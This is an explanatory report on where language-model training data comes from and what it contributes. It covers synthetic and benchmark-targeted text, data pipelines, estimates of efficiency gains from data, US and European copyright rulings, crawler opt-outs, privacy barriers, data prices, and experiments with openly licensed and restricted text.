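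Some of the gain in mathematics comes from text written with the tests in mind. One dataset contains 100 new variants of each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, and the team originally made another to raise GSM8K scores. Examples of reasoning and instructions had a broader effect, since leaving them out of an earlier mix lowered scores in all six groups of tests, including general question-answering.

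The trials also support Niklaus's findings on rewritten text. Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer pairs did at least as well as the best web pages, while its other four kinds of synthetic text did worse than natural text. The team also found test questions in existing datasets, especially Flan and Nemotron, and sometimes a complete test or validation set. Removing them lowered scores substantially on some tests, such as the reading test DROP, but not all. Other developers who use these datasets without a similar check may report inflated scores.

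### Loopie's repeated web text

*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler first stage. Loopie is a pair of mixture-of-experts models that apply each layer twice. The larger one has 20 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion of them for each token. The team at IQuest Research trained both models on four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text from Nemotron, 2.28 trillion tokens in total, although it elsewhere gives 3 trillion for this stage.

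The final pool holds 1.26 trillion tokens, more than half as many as the first stage. About 28% is instruction-style examples, 22% specialised material such as science problems, 21% code, 18% rewritten web pages, 10% mathematical web pages and only 2% ordinary web pages. The models then trained on another 2 trillion tokens of instructions, reasoning, code and tool use. If the first stage had 2.28 trillion tokens, its web text made up only about 41% of all the tokens used before reinforcement learning.

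Gao and colleagues justify the four passes by citing their earlier observation that repeating good text can work better than one pass over a larger, weaker collection. Chai and Xiong's formula would allow the larger model about eight passes, even if all 20 billion of its parameters are counted. However, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data, so the safe number may be lower. In its experiments, training once on all the unfiltered text worked better than training repeatedly on strictly filtered text, and a moderate filter would probably have done better than either.

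Loopie's developers also disagree with the usual practice of lowering the learning rate at the end of training. They say it weakens the effect of good text introduced late, so they kept the rate constant. Their main comparisons vary the architecture but not the data, so Loopie's results can't settle either question.

### Marin's pipeline

Marin, an open project, builds its mixture almost entirely from other groups' datasets. Its 152 datasets hold 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Most of the tokens come from a few large collections by the Allen Institute, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and a European Union project, and the rest includes books, mathematics problems and records of AI agents at work. Held puts the training data of recent open-weight models at 15 to 40 trillion tokens, and even Atlantic-CC, at 17.1 trillion, is near the bottom of that range.

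The pipeline, Datakit, converts all the datasets to one format and removes duplicates across them. Deduplication removed 2.13 trillion tokens, or about 8%. The share is probably small because the original publishers had already removed many duplicates. Datakit then deletes every document that shares 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, which removed another 13.66 billion tokens and left about 23.1 trillion.

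The 200 groups into which Datakit sorts the rest combine 40 topics with five quality bands. It sets the quality thresholds separately for code, prose and mathematics, so that a program doesn't have to look like a good essay. Each group needs a weight, its share of the training run. If group i has U_i distinct tokens and receives a share w_i of a run of D tokens, the model goes through it

$$\text{passes}_i=\frac{w_i\,D}{U_i}$$

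times. A group of 10 billion tokens with a 1% share of a 10-trillion-token run, for example, gets ten passes.

Marin's team set the weights using roughly 1,000 small trials, or about five per group, the same ratio as in Olmo 3.

Held argues for keeping some weaker text because a model will have to process messy text in use. That is a judgement about what the model is for, and a benchmark of well-formed questions would hardly test it. Marin's weaker text is also probably better than a raw crawl, since its largest sources had mostly passed their publishers' filters.

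### How much of the gain in efficiency came from data

Researchers measure progress in training by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one's performance. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They compared hundreds of published models, so their figure for algorithmic progress also includes improvements in data.

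Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains much of the recent gain in model performance. Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this to Qwen3's developers having more text, and text much closer to the tasks that benchmarks measure. He offers this as an opinion from experience and proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on both old and new data.

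Patel and Han later ran an experiment of this kind. Multiplying their 12-fold gain from data by their 3.7-fold gain from models would give a 44-fold gain in training efficiency. But when they changed both at once, efficiency rose only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold from 2019 to 2025. Data's share of the combined improvement therefore depends on which gain is counted first. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 92% if the data gain is counted first and about 52% if the model gain is.

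The choice of tests probably also makes data look more important. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and their 2025 dataset was built with a filter trained to find text that improves models' performance. Models trained on the Pile, which draws on 22 sources, including medical papers and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han acknowledge that tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different figures.

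Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed improvements from small models, measured how older and newer designs scale, and extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023. Their analysis accounted for a 3,360-fold gain.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs, an older network design, with transformers | 352 |
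| Better balance between model size and training tokens | 3.7 |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 |

Based on other studies, they estimated that the gain from data was no more than threefold, and they left it out of the total. They could not measure this gain in their own experiments because they compared models by loss, which depends on the text.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study covers. Patel and Han began in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and chose the best model size for every combination, so their results could not include either of the two largest gains in the table. Without those gains, the two studies' figures are close, at 2.6 and 3.7. The threefold limit on data also applies to most of the older web datasets in the DCLM study. Gundlach's team note that DCLM's developers claim a tenfold gain for their own dataset, which came out in 2024,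 after the period the team covered.

For small models since 2019, better public data has probably saved more compute than better architectures have. This may not hold for the largest models, which may need less data filtering. Patel and Han also argue that many architectural changes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

Estimates of yearly software gains from released models vary too much to be conclusive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives gains from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and calls the method quite unreliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho also guesses about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Ho thinks better data explains most of the gain, especially synthetic text and training on a stronger model's output. But Ho acknowledges a problem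 with this view, since some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, rejects the exponential estimates and treats data as a separate category.

### What closed developers do not disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the token counts, source proportions or data experiments behind their leading models. Ho points out that even the training compute is unknown for many models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate the effects of scale, progress shared across the industry and factors specific to each company. In a comparison of models that became much smaller at nearly constant performance, shared progress and company-specific factors contributed about equally. The company-specific factors could be better data,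 better algorithms or both.

Even developers who release a model's parameters often keep its training data private. Olmo 3.1 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size. It scores slightly higher than Qwen on MATH (96.2 to 95.4) but lower on graduate-level science questions (57.5 to 67.3). Without Qwen's training data, outsiders can't tell whether its lead in science comes from more text, better text or something else.

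It is also unknown whether the largest models use stricter or looser filters than the open ones, so the claim that filtering matters less at scale remains untested on the largest models. Even Olmo 3 depends partly on undisclosed data, because its midtraining mix includes reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, whose training data is not public.

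## Legal, contractual and commercial barriers to high-quality data

Good text is missing from public datasets because of ownership and privacy as well as trade secrecy. Most recent books, newspaper archives, clinical notes and company documents belong to somebody or describe people who never agreed to publication. A developer can sometimes train on such text legally but can seldom share it.

### Copyright rulings in the United States

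US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) says Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it hired a former manager from Google's book-scanning project to find a legal source. He wrote to major publishers about licences but let the talks lapse. His team instead bought millions of print books, many of them used, and had contractors cut off the bindings, scan the pages and throw away the paper.

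Anthropic tested the effect of training on more, fewer and different books, and at least two of its models used only a fraction of the scanned collection. According to the order, the company came to value books for "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of". Without them, it would have had to pay staff to write good examples, pay engineers to improve bad ones, and spend more on energy for extra training. The order shows that the company believed books were worth having, but gives no figures for how much they improved Claude.

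In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train Claude on the plaintiffs' books and to scan the print copies it had bought, but not to keep a permanent library of pirated books. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude's output to users contained copies of their work, so he did not have to decide whether such copying would be lawful.

Anthropic settled the remaining claims for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on July 20, 2026. This is about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that books without a registered copyright get nothing and that several appeals could delay payment. The settlement compensates for past piracy and does not license future training. It also sets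 no precedent, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*.

Meta won a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, in the same month as Alsup's order, but on less secure grounds. Judge Vince Chhabria thought a model might harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it never copied a sentence, a kind of harm Alsup had declined to count. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the decision, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors had not made the case for this harm. Authors with better evidence of lost sales could therefore win against a developer that had done what Meta did.

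The authors asked in 2026 for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. One of their claims is still before Chhabria. Meta obtained the books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file usually upload parts of it to others. Meta argues that any uploading was part of the same fair use, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*.

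*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* concerned curated data in the strict sense. Ross Intelligence was building a search engine for court opinions. It had about ten million of them, which are free of copyright, but needed examples of legal questions matched with good answers. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a question with four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". Many of the questions came from headnotes, the short summaries Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

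A federal appeals court ruled against Ross on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that Thomson Reuters's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them to build a direct competitor. The ruling covers 2,243 headnotes that a contractor had turned into questions with much the same wording. Thomson Reuters had earlier refused Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. The legal barrier therefore applied to the expert labels, since the raw text was free.

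Ross's system only retrieved existing passages, and the judges emphasised that the case did not involve generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect plaintiffs to test the reasoning in other AI cases. The reasoning would apply most naturally to a developer who trains on a specialist publisher's work to sell a substitute for it.

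The largest dispute began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI, and is still unresolved. Other news publishers have joined the litigation. In early November 2026, the publishers were waiting for a fair use ruling that covers 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The US government supports OpenAI's position. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training was probably fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not.

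The plaintiffs want damages for each article. At $750 per work, the usual legal minimum, damages for 10.8 million works would total $8.1 billion, although a court can count a whole collection as one work. Potential damages of that size give a developer good reason to say little about its training data while the case is open.

### Why lawful training does not produce a public dataset

Copyright consists of separate rights, including the rights to copy a work and to distribute copies. A person who buys a printed book may lend or resell it, but may not hand out duplicates. A ruling that allows a company to copy the book for its own training therefore doesn't allow the company to publish the copy.

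Alsup approved the scanning on narrow grounds. Each digital file replaced a paper book that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed, so the number of copies did not grow, and no file left the company. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* likewise says the scanned library was fair use because the files were not redistributed. Uploading the same files as an open dataset would meet neither condition, and readers could download the books instead of buying them.

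Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, circulated freely as part of the Pile until August 2023, when its host removed it after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Researchers who had used it could no longer legally share the exact data behind their results.

As a result, each developer has to buy and scan the same books itself. Entangled Text's *Meta called pirated book sites 'unsafe' and switched to scanning print books* (2026) reports that authors suing Meta allege it began buying and scanning books under the name Project Vellum, and that an internal presentation gave the Anthropic ruling as the reason. A company can afford this more easily than a university can. Common Crawl does republish copyrighted web pages, but their owners had already put them online for anyone to read.

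### Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for "text and data mining", unless the owner has opted out. For material online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Universities and other research organisations have a separate exception that owners cannot opt out of. Since August 2025 the AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. Owners can see from the summary roughly what a developer used, but it does not provide data that anyone can train on.

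British law has a narrower exception, which covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader one with an opt-out, and many writers and musicians opposed it.

European courts have also disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the mining exception did not cover this memorisation. The same month, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London decided that an image model was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because it did not store them. If the Munich view prevails, releasing a model's parameters could carry some of the same legal risk as releasing its training data. Neither ruling settles the question, because both were first-instance decisions and they concerned different kinds of model.

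### Opt-outs and paid crawling

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away using robots.txt, a file at a fixed address on the site that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Crawlers can ignore it. Terms of service can forbid copying by contract, but they are written for people, and crawlers can't easily interpret them.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured restrictions in both robots.txt files and terms of service. The study examined about 14,000 web domains that supply the datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, using archived copies of the sites to track changes in their rules. Within a year, from 2023 to 2024, new robots.txt rules had fully restricted at least 5% of all tokens in C4 and at least 28% of those from its best-maintained and most important sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

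The gap between 5% and 28% matters for quality because sites with paid writers and active owners are the most likely to opt out. A crawler that respects opt-outs therefore loses a larger share of good text than of text overall. The gap between robots.txt and the terms of service is harder to interpret. Some owners may object to AI training but not know how to tell a crawler, while others may have copied standard legal wording without thinking about AI.

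An opt-out also doesn't remove copies that already exist. C4, built from a 2019 crawl, is still available to download. Developers who collected pages before the restrictions therefore have an advantage over newcomers, and an open dataset that follows those restrictions today will contain less current journalism than older datasets did when they were built.

Later figures suggest that AI crawlers ignore robots.txt more often than they used to. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI developers, found that the share of AI crawler requests that ignored the file rose from 3.3% at the end of 2024 to about 13% by the middle of 2025. TollBit profits from publishers' worry about this, and its customers aren't a random sample of the web, but an increase is plausible.

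In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. It also started a trial in which a site can set a price per page. A crawler that requests a page gets either the text or a message with the price.

At one cent per page, crawling the 2.16 billion pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 release would cost $21.6 million. The buyer has to pay before seeing whether a page is useful. A developer that keeps one page in 60, roughly the proportion of text that survives DCLM's filters, would pay 60 cents for each page it used. Paid crawling therefore suits sites whose quality is known in advance. A nonprofit archive that gives its pages away could hardly afford to pay for them, and few sites would sell to it on those terms.

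### Patient records, company files and private chats

Hospitals can't sell access to their records as freely as copyright owners can license their work. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, generally bars hospitals and insurers from releasing identifiable records without the patient's authorisation, except for purposes such as treatment and payment. They may share records that no longer identify anyone. To meet this standard, they can either remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most places smaller than a state, or have an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

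Removing only the names is not enough, because ordinary details single people out in combination. Suppose that 10,000 people live in a postcode area and that their ages are spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 2 × 365 × 80 = 58,400 combinations of sex and date of birth, so the chance that nobody else in the area shares a given person's combination is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{58{,}400}\right)^{9{,}999}\approx 0.84$$

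Latanya Sweeney, a privacy researcher, estimated from census data that ZIP code, date of birth and sex together uniquely identify 87% of Americans. In the 1990s she identified the hospital records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching them to a voter list.

Clinical notes are the most useful part of a medical record for a language model, and the hardest to anonymize. A note might mention a rare disease, an unusual job and an accident reported in the local newspaper, which together could identify the patient. MIMIC, a collection of records from a Boston hospital, includes hundreds of thousands of discharge summaries with the identifiers removed. Researchers still have to complete a training course and sign an agreement not to share the data before they can use the notes. They can train a model on the text but can't add it to an open pretraining dataset.

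The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, treats health information as a special category that organisations may process only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research. The law still covers a record whose name has been replaced with a code if the holder can reasonably link it back to the patient. Anonymous data is exempt, but a hospital would find it hard to prove that thousands of pages of free text are anonymous.

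Trade-secret law often discourages companies from sharing their documents, because it protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A firm that published its engineering reports as training data would permanently lose that protection. Company files also contain customers' and suppliers' information, which contracts may forbid the firm to share. The best-known public collection of ordinary business email, about half a million messages from the energy company Enron, exists because a US regulator released it during a fraud investigation. The employees who wrote the messages had no say in their release or their inclusion in the Pile.

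Conversations with chatbots are valuable because they show what people actually ask for. The bankruptcy of Character.AI, which offers AI companions, has tested how well a company's privacy promises protect them. TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026) that the attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI, December 2026) states that user data will move with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Releasing the chats publicly would be far harder to justify than selling them to one company, because nobody could take them back.

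### Prices and the incentive to keep data private

Even where the law allows a sale, the price can rule out large-scale use. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI developer would pay $5,000 per book for a three-year licence, with the author and publisher each receiving half. The table converts this and other prices into a cost per million tokens, assuming 130,000 tokens per book.

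| Source of text | Price | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Used print book, bought and scanned (assumed price) | $10 | $77 |
| Anthropic settlement | $3,109 per book | $24,000 |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 per book | $38,000 |
| Expert-written answer of 500 tokens (assumed two hours at $85) | $170 | $340,000 |

A trillion tokens would take about 7.7 million books, which would cost roughly $77 million to buy and scan at the assumed price, and $38 billion to license. No developer would pay for the licenses if it could lawfully buy and scan the books instead. Alsup and Chhabria both declined to treat lost licensing fees for training as a harm that counts against fair use, so their rulings weaken publishers' bargaining position for any book on general sale. The rulings are much less useful to a developer who wants text that isn't for sale, such as a hospital's notes or a law firm's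 memos.

Expert-written examples are by far the most expensive text per token, but post-training needs few of them. At $170 each, 1,000 examples, the number LIMA and s1 used, would cost $170,000. The hourly rate in the table comes from Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade AI training examples and said in 2025 that it paid this much on average. Harder examples can take far longer than the two hours assumed here, especially if other experts check them.

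Suppliers have grown quickly because of this demand. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that investors recently valued Snorkel AI at more than $3.5 billion. The company used to sell labelling software and now sells finished datasets. The article also describes a way to label data with less of experts' scarce time. For a model that screens cancer patients for clinical trials, specialists at a New York hospital wrote eight rules that labelled records automatically, then checked and improved the rules against 3,200 records labelled by experts.

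A company that has paid for such data gains nothing by making it public, because competitors could then copy it at almost no cost and get the same benefit. A private dataset can be worth more to its owner as an advantage over rivals than as a product. Thomson Reuters, for example, refused to license headnotes to Ross and trained its own AI search on them.

Disclosing training data also exposes developers to lawsuits. Meta's 2023 paper on its first Llama model named Books3 among the training sources, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* cited this in their complaint. The Llama 2 paper described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. In *Bartz*, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing the make-up of its training mixes and then took it back, which led to a further dispute. Copyright litigation is therefore partly responsible for the secrecy that prevents outsiders from comparing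 the largest models' data.

### Ways around the barriers

Licensing is the most straightforward remedy and works best when a single owner, such as a news publisher, holds a large archive. Rights to books are spread among many authors and publishers. Meta tried to license books but gave up because, according to Chhabria's decision, it proved "more difficult than anticipated". A licence to train also rarely includes the right to republish, so it helps the buyer but not open research. Developers can avoid negotiation by using only openly licensed text, with some loss of coverage.

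Another option is to train the model on the data owner's computers. The records stay there, the developer sends in the training program, and only the finished model leaves. This prevents bulk copying, but the model may have memorised passages, so the owner has to check it before release or keep it on those computers too. The developer also can't easily read the text to clean it, or combine it with another owner's text.

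Keeping data in a secure system does not settle the question of consent. Researchers in England trained a model called Foresight on records from 57 million people, with direct identifiers removed, inside the NHS's secure environment. NHS England paused the project in 2025 after doctors' organisations objected that it had not consulted them about this use of general practice data.

Federated learning extends the idea to several owners. Each one trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changed parameters. A central server averages them, usually in proportion to each owner's number of records, and sends out the result for another round:

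$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k$$

Here θ_k is the model from owner k, which holds n_k of the n records. A hospital with 9,000 records would get nine times the weight of a clinic with 1,000. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, every owner has to send and receive 14 gigabytes per round and needs hardware that can train the model. The usual methods for removing duplicates don't work across owners, because nobody sees all the text.

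The parameters can also leak information, and researchers have reconstructed training examples from the updates that participants send. Adding random noise during training limits how much any one record can affect the model, which gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy but makes the model worse. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with this protection in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

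Data owners can avoid sharing original records by publishing synthetic ones, such as invented patient notes or company emails with the same general features. A generator trained on the real records may repeat some of them. Without that training, it can supply the format of a clinical note but no new knowledge of what happens to patients. Owners can add noise here too, but the noise obscures rare cases first, and those are often the reason for wanting the data.

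Rewording copyrighted text also carries legal risk. Ross's contractor turned headnotes into questions rather than copying them into the search engine, and the court still found infringement where the questions stayed close to the originals. Machine rewriting that keeps only a page's facts is legally safer because copyright doesn't protect facts. But separating facts from expression depends on the wording of each document, and a developer who rewrites billions of pages can't check them all.

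## Experiments on what restricted and specialist data adds

Leaving text out of a dataset hurts a model only if the model can't learn the same things from the remaining text. Researchers have measured the effect on performance by training models on openly licensed text alone, and by removing restricted pages from ordinary datasets. Others have added specialist text, such as financial news or hospital notes, and tested whether performance improved.

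### Models trained on openly licensed text

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, patents, court decisions and Stack Exchange. The team left out machine-written text because it is unsettled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. Filtering left 1.8 terabytes, called the Comma dataset. The team then trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over seven tests in the average column.

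| Training data | Average | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 43.7 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 |
| OSCAR, a lightly filtered web dataset | 40.9 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 |
| Comma dataset | 40.8 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 |
| The Pile | 39.6 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 |
| Common Corpus | 37.6 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 |

Models trained on the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, matched models trained on FineWeb on exam questions but did much worse on HellaSwag, which tests understanding of everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the Common Pile has too little writing about hobbies and personal life, which helps on HellaSwag.

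They also trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. It averaged 54.7 on 11 tests, while five models of the same size and training budget, all trained on unlicensed text, averaged between 48.6 and 54.5. Comma's lead comes from two programming tests. On the other nine, it averaged 58.9, while four of the five other models averaged 59.7 to 59.9. A second version, trained on two trillion tokens, averaged 57.4, between Llama 2 (55.8) and DeepSeek's model (58.8), although some sources were used 16 times in its training. The comparison models date from 2023 and 2024, so these results don't show that Comma's training data matches today's best web datasets.

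A later comparison was less favourable to openly licensed data. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens from each of nine datasets. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu averaged 57% on 11 tests, compared with 50% for Comma and 47% for the English part of Common Corpus. Comma and Common Corpus, the two openly licensed sets, scored below all six datasets with mixed or unspecified licences at every model size. Those six included the Pile, which Comma had narrowly beaten in Kandpal's shorter runs. On the harder ARC science questions, Comma scored 36% and FineWeb-Edu 48%.

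*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025), a newer dataset of 211 billion tokens, nearly closes this gap, with an average of 56%. It combines openly licensed text and government websites with a large amount of mathematics, reasoning and instructions, much of it synthetic. Most of the improvement comes from MMLU and CommonsenseQA, where instruction-like text helps most. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu leads by 64% to 59%. Nguyen and colleagues report that their dataset surpassed FineWeb-Edu on a set of ten tests, but scores on the same ten from Nezhurina and colleagues, an overlapping team, put FineWeb-Edu about 3 points ahead.

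MixtureVitae is also weaker evidence that models can do without restricted text, because some of its synthetic data comes from models, such as Microsoft's Phi-3, that were trained on ordinary web pages.

Common Corpus has about two trillion tokens, more than its scores suggest, but it covers many languages and consists mostly of public-domain documents. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on it and describe the results in *Common Corpus* as comparable to those of similar-sized models. Their model scored 79.7% on a multilingual grammar test, against 79.9% for Google's Gemma 3 1B. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, where guessing scores 50%, their model scored 52.6% and Gemma 59.4%. The models had different training budgets, so Nezhurina's comparison is better evidence about the data.

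### Old books

Out-of-copyright books are the largest supply of edited prose that anyone may share. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released 983,004 volumes from Harvard's library, containing 242 billion tokens. About 60% of the collection dates from 1820 to 1920. The report describes how the team cleaned and catalogued the books but includes no training experiment.

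The closest test is talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 and has a twin with the same architecture and training compute. The twin was trained on FineWeb, a dataset of web text, and *Introducing talkie* reports that talkie scored lower.

Some of the deficit comes from scanning. According to The Decoder, training on the output of standard text-recognition software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same compute. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The age of the books matters too, since cleaning can't add knowledge of the past century. Kandpal and colleagues set their mix partly by training a separate model on each large source. They repeated research papers and Stack Exchange six times but used most books from before 1929 once and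 only a quarter of the Library of Congress's books. These results provide little evidence about recent books.

### Removing sites that opt out

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how crawling opt-outs affect model performance. They removed every page of FineWeb-Edu whose site was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the dataset by 8%, and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from the full and reduced sets. The full-set model averaged 42.5% on ten tests and the reduced-set model 42.8%, a difference well within the noise. Removing another 1,158 news publishers gave an average of 42.6%.

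Copying probably explains much of this. Fan's team found passages from *The New York Times* in 0.35% of the full set's documents and still in 0.27% of the reduced set's, mostly because other sites had republished them. Suppose that n pages state a fact and that each page has the same chance q of being removed, independently of the others. The chance that the fact disappears is

$$P(\text{lost})=q^{n}$$

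If each page is removed independently with probability q = 8%, a fact that appears on one page has an 8% chance of being lost, a fact on two pages 0.6%, and a fact on three 0.05%. The risk is higher in fields where the main publishers all opt out, because the removals are then not independent.

Medicine seems to be such a field. The team took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that allow crawling and trained it on another 100 billion. Restoring the blocked medical sites for this last stage raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of public-health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Restoring news or science sites made no consistent difference. The medical gain is small and was not clear in a shorter run. The reduced dataset also weakened the models' handling of facts from tables and of deliberately misleading claims.

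Developers of at least one released model have accepted the loss from excluding opted-out sites. *Apertus* (2025) describes removing these sites from both FineWeb and its multilingual version, including pages that Common Crawl had collected before the owners objected. The measured loss is almost zero, but it may grow if many more sites opt out, because fewer copies of the same material would remain.

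### Copyrighted books and newspapers in Norwegian

In a small language, the same information appears in fewer public texts, so restricted text should matter more. The National Library of Norway has digitised nearly all Norwegian books and about 85% of the country's newspapers. With the publishers' consent, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without this material (*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, 2024). The base dataset had 40 billion words and the extended one had 82 billion. Both models trained for the same number of steps, about 256 billion tokens.

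The team also continued training the base model for 10,000 steps on separate parts of the restricted collection. The table shows the average change from the base model's performance on 28 Norwegian tasks.

| Added text | Change |
|---|---|
| Full extended dataset, from the start | +6.7% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.2% |
| Fiction books | −1.4% |

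Some of these gains may come from the quantity of data and training. The base model went through its data about three times and the extended model only twice, and the base model was not given an extra 10,000 steps for comparison. But the extra steps can't explain why newspapers helped and novels did not. Fiction made the model's writing more varied, and no task tested storytelling, so the drop in scores with fiction partly reflects the choice of tasks.

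When De la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, the extended dataset made very little difference. They suggest that a model already trained on a great deal of text may gain little from more of any kind, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data may have included similar material. In either case, the value of restricted text depends on the model's earlier training.

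Litigation has produced few measurements of what such data adds. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta cited an expert's finding that a single book changed its model's benchmark scores by less than 0.06%, no more than noise. That figure is relevant to what one author might claim, but it can't be multiplied by the number of books to estimate the value of a whole library, because books overlap in content. If one book is removed from the training data, the others still supply much of what it contained, which isn't the case if all of them are removed.

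### BloombergGPT and the stronger general model

In 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, on a mix of 51% financial and 49% general text. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, other researchers found that GPT-4, a general model, did better on most of the same tests. On ConvFinQA, which requires calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% of questions correctly, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT.

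GPT-4's training probably used more than 100 times as much compute as BloombergGPT's. Its lead therefore shows that specialising helped less than using a much larger general model, but it doesn't show that financial text was useless. BloombergGPT also wasn't much of a test of private data, because financial web pages made up 42% of its training mix and Bloomberg's own writing only 0.7%.

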